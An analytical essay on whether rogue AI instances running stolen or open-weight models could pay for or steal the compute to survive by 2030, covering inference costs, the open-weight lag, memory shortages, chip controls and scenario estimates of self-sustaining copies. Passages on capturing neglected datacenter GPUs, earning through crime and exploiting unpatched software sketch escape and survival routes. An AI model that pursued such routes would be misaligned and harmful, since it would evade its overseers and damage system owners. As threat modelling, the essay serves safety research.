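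Other forecasters expect a longer wait. In July 2026 the blogger solresol estimated that open-weight models would take 4 to 8 months to match a closed one, and that it would take 10 to 20 more before a model with the same skill fits on a gaming card. That makes 14 to 28 months, with roughly another year before an ordinary office computer can run such a model. In 2028 or 2029, by this estimate, a gaming card would run a "Mythos-class" model, one as strong as the Claude Mythos model that Anthropic announced in April 2026. solresol admits to a poor forecasting record, mostly from being too cautious.

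Saagar Pateder reached a similar date by a different method in *Mythos-class models will diffuse throughout the world by 2029*. He plotted the scores of the best closed models, the best open-weight models (which he assumed to be about four months behind) and the best models that fit on a laptop, then looked for the date when the laptop line would reach the current frontier. He assumed that laptops would not gain memory at a given price, so the date would be earlier if they did. The laptops he considered cost between $1,000 and $5,000. He also expects models to match the frontier on benchmarks 6 to 12 months before they match it on real work.

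CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, which came out in December 2025. Osman's forecast that one RTX 5090 would run a model as good as GLM-5.2 by late 2027 therefore implies a lag of about two years.

| Basis | Lag | When one gaming card matches the best public models of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's 2025 study, short end | 6 months | June 2027 |
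| Epoch AI's index, April 2026 | 12.5 months | December 2027 |
| Osman's forecast | about 24 months | late 2028 |
| solresol's steps, long end | 28 months | April 2029 |
| The same, plus Pateder's longest allowance for real work | 40 months | April 2030 |

Even the latest date in the table is before the end of 2030. But the rows are not independent, because they all rely on benchmark scores and both bloggers start from a gap of about four months between open and closed models. Epoch AI's study covered about two years of small models and ended more than four years before the last date in the table.

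Counting parameters gives a smaller margin. Nobody outside the companies knows how large the best public models are, but if one had five trillion parameters, an equally good model would have to be 125 times smaller to fit Epoch AI's limit of 40 billion for an RTX 5090. Reaching that size would take until January 2029 at the tenfold yearly shrinkage that Puri measured, or until spring 2031 at threefold a year.

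Laptop data give some support to the faster rate. In *The Hardware Stood Still*, ailocal relays a calculation by Clement Delangue, who runs Hugging Face. The most expensive MacBook Pro had 128 GB of memory in both May 2024 and May 2026, but improvements in the models alone raised the score of the best open model that fit on it from 10 to 47 on one benchmark index.

### What that level of skill would cost to run

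Premise 2 concerns price and scarcity. A lone copy on eight rented B300 chips cost about $2,100 a day at November 2026 rents, and that server can hold a model of up to about four trillion parameters at 4 bits. The table shows how the daily rent, and the $40 per million tokens that Anthropic charges for Claude Fable 5.2's output, would fall at several yearly rates of decline.

| Yearly fall | Fall by December 2030 | A million tokens that cost $40 | A copy that costs $2,100 a day |
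|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold (Du's mid-tier models) | 6-fold | $6.69 | $351 |
| 3-fold (better algorithms only) | 81-fold | 49 cents | $26 |
| 5-fold | 625-fold | 6 cents | $3.36 |
| 13-fold (Roodman and Bye) | 28,561-fold | 0.14 cents | 7 cents |

The 3-fold row, which uses the estimate in *The Price of Progress*, is the best guide for a rogue instance. It gives $26 a day, less than half the daily rent for one H100 in October 2026.

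The fastest row is not believable as a forecast for a lone copy, because 7 cents buys only enough electricity to run a 20-watt device for a day. The decline that Roodman and Bye measured also slows over time for a given level of skill. gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026) summarises an argument by Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI for a 5-fold to 10-fold yearly decline. At 10-fold, a $50,000 task would cost about $500 after two years.

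Du's rate, which follows market tiers, is the slow case and is based on the longest record, with prices from 2020 to early 2026. Epoch AI's price data cover about two years and end in March 2025, so using them for December 2030 means extrapolating almost six years past the data.

Token prices were still falling in the summer of 2026. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* reports that OpenAI cut GPT-5.6 Luna's input price by 80%, to 20 cents per million tokens. The cut helps an agent that uses OpenAI's servers, but not an instance that runs its own weights. Price falls may also slow. According to *The Epoch Brief* of June 2026, Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI found that demand for tokens seems to be growing much faster than supply.

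### Earning and stealing with older skills

Even on a cheap machine, a rogue instance can't sustain itself unless its model can earn money, which is the subject of premise 4. Matching the best public models of December 2026 would not guarantee that. Those models lost money in all 15 businesses that Andon Labs let them run. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, neither Fable 5.2 nor GPT-6.2 Astra met Epoch AI's standard for an employee on tasks from its own work. By 2030, a rogue instance with the same skills would be selling to clients who could buy something much better.

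The instance would also have higher costs per token than hosted providers. In 2026, running a lone copy of Kimi K2.6 cost seven or eight times as much per token as customers paid for a hosted model. If providers' prices kept falling 5-fold a year and a lone copy's costs only 3-fold, the gap would widen by two-thirds each year and reach roughly 58-fold by December 2030. This is an upper estimate. Part of the fall in providers' prices comes from thinner profits, which cannot shrink forever, and part comes from cheaper hardware, which instances can sometimes rent too.

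Pateder argues that once a model is good enough for a task, such as ordering a burrito bowl, extra intelligence stops improving the result. As this becomes true of more paid work, a rogue instance with an older model would lose fewer jobs on quality, but clients would then choose on price, where it does worse.

A gaming card and its electricity cost only about $4 a day. An instance would need very little work to cover that, and it might find that work in crime or a neglected part of a market. Hardware would be a minor expense in 2030, and the obstacle would be finding customers and getting paid.

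Premise 3, that the instance must pay at all, also looks weaker. Guan and colleagues estimate the stock of datacenter GPUs at 15 to 20 million. That stock is growing, though more slowly than the 2.5-fold a year that Epoch AI gives for computing power sold, because each new chip is faster. If it grew by half each year, there would be 75 to 100 million GPUs by late 2030. If owners neglected one in a thousand, a thief could find 75,000 to 100,000. Both the 50% growth rate and the neglected fraction are guesses, and better defensive tools could make the fraction much smaller.

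### Whether the best models of 2030 will need datacenters

If an instance has to keep up with the frontier, premise 1 seems likely to hold. A comment on *Claude Mythos 3 capabilities and additions*, a post about Anthropic's model, gives the best available guess about future model sizes. The commenter assumed that Mythos has about 10 trillion parameters and expected companies to stay near that size until Nvidia's next generation of large racks arrives in 2028 or 2029. Companies could then serve models of 30 to 70 trillion parameters just as efficiently. Another commenter disagreed about how models would grow, expecting an increase mainly in the parameters used for each token. Either kind of growth would make a lone copy more expensive to run. The first would require more memory, and the second would also require more bandwidth.

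A model with 30 to 70 trillion parameters takes up 15 to 35 TB at 4 bits per parameter. Holding it would take 53 to 122 B300 chips, which would cost $13,800 to $31,800 a day at November 2026 rents. A consumer machine with 1 TB of memory, twice as much as the largest of 2026, would hold a model of less than two trillion parameters, so it would be 16 to 38 times too small. The 30 to 70 trillion range is one person's estimate based on how much memory future racks will hold, and it assumes hardware about two years beyond any on sale.

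Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, argued that hardware cost would be a lasting barrier in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* in April 2026. He estimated that serving a model of eight trillion parameters would take roughly 100 H100s and cost about $10,000 a day, so far fewer people could run such a model than could download it. He cautioned that the numbers weren't exact, and they may be too high for a single copy. At 4 bits, the weights would fit on 50 H100s, which would cost about $3,300 a day at October's rents. An instance earning what agents earned in 2026 still couldn't cover that.

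Epoch AI's index can be used to project roughly how far small models will trail the best ones. The best models' score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and small models have gained 13.7 a year by the figure that Zhou and Freeman used. If both trends held until the end of 2030, the best models would score about 227 and small models about 210, a score the best models would have reached in the autumn of 2029. Epoch AI fitted its trend line to 21 months of data and extended it only to January 2027, whereas this projection runs four and a half years past the data. In one short test of the line, GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in September 2026, almost exactly as projected.

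Some of the trends behind larger models cannot last until 2030. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's spending on computing has grown 4-fold a year and is now about $40 billion a year. Four more years of that growth would bring it to about $10 trillion a year. If spending levels off, model sizes may too, and the gap between datacenter and consumer hardware would stop growing.

In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Neil Thompson, who directs the FutureTech group at MIT, describes the disagreement as a choice between two futures. In the first, only big models have advanced capabilities, so a few companies or countries dominate and protecting their models from theft becomes crucial. In the second, small models have them too, and better tools spread to poorer countries and to cybercriminals. Lambert expects something like the first for general ability, though he thinks open-weight models may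 stay close in coding. Pateder and solresol expect the second, with a delay of two or three years.

### Working several months behind the defenders

A rogue instance using an open-weight model would trail the frontier by as long as open developers take to catch up, which was four to seven months in 2026. Epoch AI's index gives an average lag of four months, and CAISI's comparison of GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.2 gives six. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) reports a lag of four months on short cybersecurity tasks and just under seven on long simulated attacks, down from a range of 6–10 months through most of 2025.

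The range of past lags is a safer guide to 2030 than a trend line. Epoch AI found that since 2023, Chinese models, including most of the strongest open-weight ones, have been between 4 and 14 months behind American ones. Trend lines can point in opposite directions. Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (2026), a half-joking post that also tested 17 other benchmarks, fitted a line to the shrinking gap on one benchmark and found that it would reach zero on that date. The day has since passed, and in October the best open-weight model was still six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. Epoch AI, however, measured a lag of about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026, and at that pace it would reach a year by the end of 2030.

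How much such a lag matters depends on the task. In 2026 it mattered a great deal for paid work. The best agent's success rate on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months, so an instance a year behind would have been nearly worthless to a client who could afford the newer model.

Attacking computers is different, because defenders do not update everything at once. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Mozilla had published the fixes but had not yet sent them to users. The model could therefore exploit flaws that Mozilla had already found and fixed, as long as it built the attack before users received the update. Renting an H100 for 15 days also cost about $1,000, so an instance could recover the cost of an attack by capturing one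 such chip for about that long.

AISI calls the lag a window in which defenders with the best closed models can prepare. In its tests, a long simulated attack cost about $46 to run with GLM-5.2, compared with $85 with Claude Opus 4.5. But the simulated networks had no active defenders, and GLM-5.2 stalled partway through the 32-step attack on a corporate network. AISI also warns that the July result doesn't show whether open models will reproduce the larger jumps that Mythos and GPT-5.5 made in April.

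*Claude Mythos 3 capabilities and additions* argues that attackers will use their tokens on the easiest targets, which forces defenders as a group to buy most of the tokens. This helps a weak rogue instance, which needs only some machines and can ignore the well-run ones. solresol expects 2028 to be a very bad year for household devices and consumer routers, because nothing built before 2026 would be safe from models that anyone could run by then.

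Others expect defenders to gain as much as attackers do. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in, and that Delangue thinks such systems could stop millions of attacks. Papadatos, a critic quoted there, replied that a hospital cannot change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang does. Epoch AI's polls of American adults give Delangue's view a little support, since they found no detectable increase in cyber incidents between June and September 2026. But a poll of individuals would not pick up an intrusion on a company's GPU server.

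### How long memory will stay scarce

A lasting shortage of memory could revive the objection even for old skills, because a lone copy needs memory more than anything else. Memory makers expect a long shortage. Samsung expects it to be worse in 2027 than in 2026 and to last through 2028 (Chen 2026, *Samsung*). Micron had already committed most of next year's supply by October (Swain 2026, *Memory squeeze set to tighten through 2028, Micron says*). The head of SK Hynix forecast that demand would exceed supply "even beyond 2030" (Tom's Hardware, *SK Hynix says 2027 will be the worst year for memory shortage*).

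Market researchers are mostly less gloomy:

- TrendForce expects prices to stabilise in 2027 and fall in 2028, according to Morales (2026), in *Memory shortage could ease years earlier than RAM makers claim*.
- Sigmaintell, a Beijing consultancy, expects the gap between supply and demand to narrow sharply in 2027 and the market possibly to shrink in 2029, according to Chiang (2026), in *Sigmaintell*.
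- Deloitte does not expect the new factories to deliver until 2029 or 2030, according to GamesBeat's *RAMageddon*.

Memory makers gain when customers fear a long shortage, and Samsung was moving 60% to 70% of its capacity into binding multi-year agreements when it made its forecast. But The Next Web's *The AI boom broke the memory market* points out that a new memory factory takes at least three years to start producing, so little that companies start now can ease the shortage before 2030.

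*RAM Prices in 2027* (Pritchard, 2026) puts the average American price of a 32 GB memory kit at about $675 in late November, or $21 per GB, and still rising. At that price, the 500 GB needed to hold a trillion-parameter model would cost about $10,500, without the rest of the computer. Consumers may also get a smaller share of memory output. Wccftech's *SK Hynix Warns DRAM Supply Growth Will Lag Demand Through 2028* gives an estimate that servers will take 53% of memory by 2030, up from 38% in 2025. Total output would have to grow by about a third for everyone else to get as much as they did in 2025.

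These pressures delay cheap copies but probably don't prevent them. Deloitte expected memory prices to rise 4-fold over 2026. If the whole machine became four times as expensive and stayed so, progress at 3-fold a year would offset the increase in 15 months. At Du's slow rate it would take three years, long enough for the objection to hold until well after 2030.

A glut would do the opposite. If the demand that is filling datacenters dropped suddenly, their owners would sell or rent out the chips they no longer needed. They will sell some anyway as the chips age. Nvidia introduced the V100 in 2017 and the H100 in 2022, so by 2030 the H100 will be as old as the V100 was in 2025. In 2026, a hobbyist built a machine with three V100s for $1,042 in total. If a used H100 sold for $1,000 and ran for four years, it would cost 68 cents a day, plus $2.52 a day for electricity.

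### Limits on open weights

Governments or companies could also try to keep strong models out of reach. A rogue instance can only run weights that someone has published, leaked or lost, so a halt to open releases would stop the supply of newer models, but it could not recall older ones. AISI notes that once a model's weights are public, it is permanently impossible to monitor its users or withdraw it.

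A halt at the end of 2026 would still keep rogue instances near the frontier of early 2026, unless thieves stole better weights. Kimi K3 scored 157 on Epoch AI's index in July 2026, about the same as the best models that February. Developers could keep compressing K3 and its contemporaries until a similar model fitted on a gaming card, but it would be harder for them to surpass that level without training large models of their own.

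Few people expect such a halt. The LessWrong user clickyquack argues in *clickyquack's shortform* that only China could prevent open models as strong as Mythos, because nobody else is likely to release one. Chinese companies might keep their best models private as training becomes more expensive, or the Chinese government might start to worry about the models and regulate them. Either could plausibly happen well before 2030. Lambert expects the best open-weight models to fall further behind in any case, but he thinks a ban in one country would only move the centre of open development to another.

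American policy was leaning toward open weights in 2026. The White House's voluntary framework reviews some closed models for cyber risk but reportedly does not cover open ones so far, according to The Next Web. State of AI describes investors and policymakers as increasingly agreeing that America should release more weights, and cites the $2 billion that Reflection AI raised to build an open frontier laboratory. This American support for open weights also weakens clickyquack's claim that only China matters.

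### Why controls on chips may miss consumer hardware

Controls on accelerator sales are meant for companies and countries that want to train large models, and they restrict little of what a lone copy needs to run. A rule based on arithmetic speed will miss computers like the Mac Studio, which are slow at arithmetic but have plenty of memory, and a rule that covers only datacenter chips will miss gaming cards that can run a model with 40 billion parameters.

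Extending the rules to gaming cards and large laptops would catch very many harmless buyers, and solresol considers it hopeless. A person can carry a graphics card across a border in a suitcase, and file-sharing networks would go on supplying the weights even if Hugging Face closed. Puri's finding that ordinary businesses need more computing power than criminals do also suggests that rules strict enough to stop criminals would restrict businesses too. New rules also wouldn't remove the machines that people already own.

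Export controls don't fully block even the hardware they target. Epoch AI found a pattern in trade data consistent with the smuggling of more than $3 billion worth of chips into China through Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, or about 100,000 chips at $30,000 each. Smuggled chips usually go to companies that keep them busy, so few would become available to rogue instances, but the estimate suggests that smugglers can move chips on this scale unnoticed.

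Chip controls could support the objection indirectly by slowing the developers of open-weight models. Epoch AI estimates that one of China's largest AI datacenters, Huawei's in Horinger, has 7% of the computing capacity of the largest in the world. If that shortage widens the lag of Chinese models from 4 months towards 14, the best models that a rogue instance can download in 2030 will be most of a year older than they would otherwise be. Requiring checks on everyone who rents a large server would also make those models harder to run, but neither measure would affect a small model on a gaming card.

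### Scenarios for December 2030

The table shows how many copies could cover their own costs if together they earned $100,000 a day, which is a guess. That is 40 times what buyers paid AI agents per day for services in November 2026, by the highest count, and about what thieves have charged to a single stolen account in a day. The number of copies is this total divided by the daily cost of one copy at November 2026 rents.

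| Scenario | Other assumptions | Capability | Cost per copy per day | Copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model on rented chips | Stolen weights, 30 to 70 trillion parameters at 4 bits | Equal to the best of 2030 | $13,800 to $31,800 | 3 to 7 |
| Best open-weight model on rented chips | 8 trillion parameters at 4 bits | 4 to 14 months behind | $3,650 | 27 |
| Skill of December 2026, slow price fall | Costs fall 1.6-fold a year | 4 years behind | $351 | 285 |
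| Skill of December 2026, faster price fall | Costs fall 3-fold a year | 4 years behind | $26 | about 3,800 |
| Gaming card, memory still scarce | Card costs four times its 2025 price; long consumer lag | 28 months behind | $9 | about 11,000 |
| Gaming card, memory cheap again | Card costs its 2025 price; short consumer lag | 1 year behind | $4 | about 25,000 |
| Captured datacenter chips | One chip in 1,000 neglected; one copy on each | 1 year behind | Nothing | 75,000 to 100,000 |

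The last row is an upper bound, since it assumes that instances find every neglected chip and owners reclaim none. The rows for gaming cards are also generous, because somebody would have to buy and install the cards.

The middle rows conflict with the gaming-card rows below them. Nobody would pay $26 a day for four-year-old skill if a gaming card could run something three years newer for $4. They conflict because the middle rows extend price trends and the gaming-card rows extend benchmark scores. If developers have tuned small models to the benchmarks, the middle rows are closer to the truth.

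The number of copies in every paying row scales in proportion to the assumed income. An income of $1 million a day would support 30 to 70 frontier copies and 250,000 copies on gaming cards, if that many cards were available. The few dozen frontier copies might worry defenders more than all the others combined.
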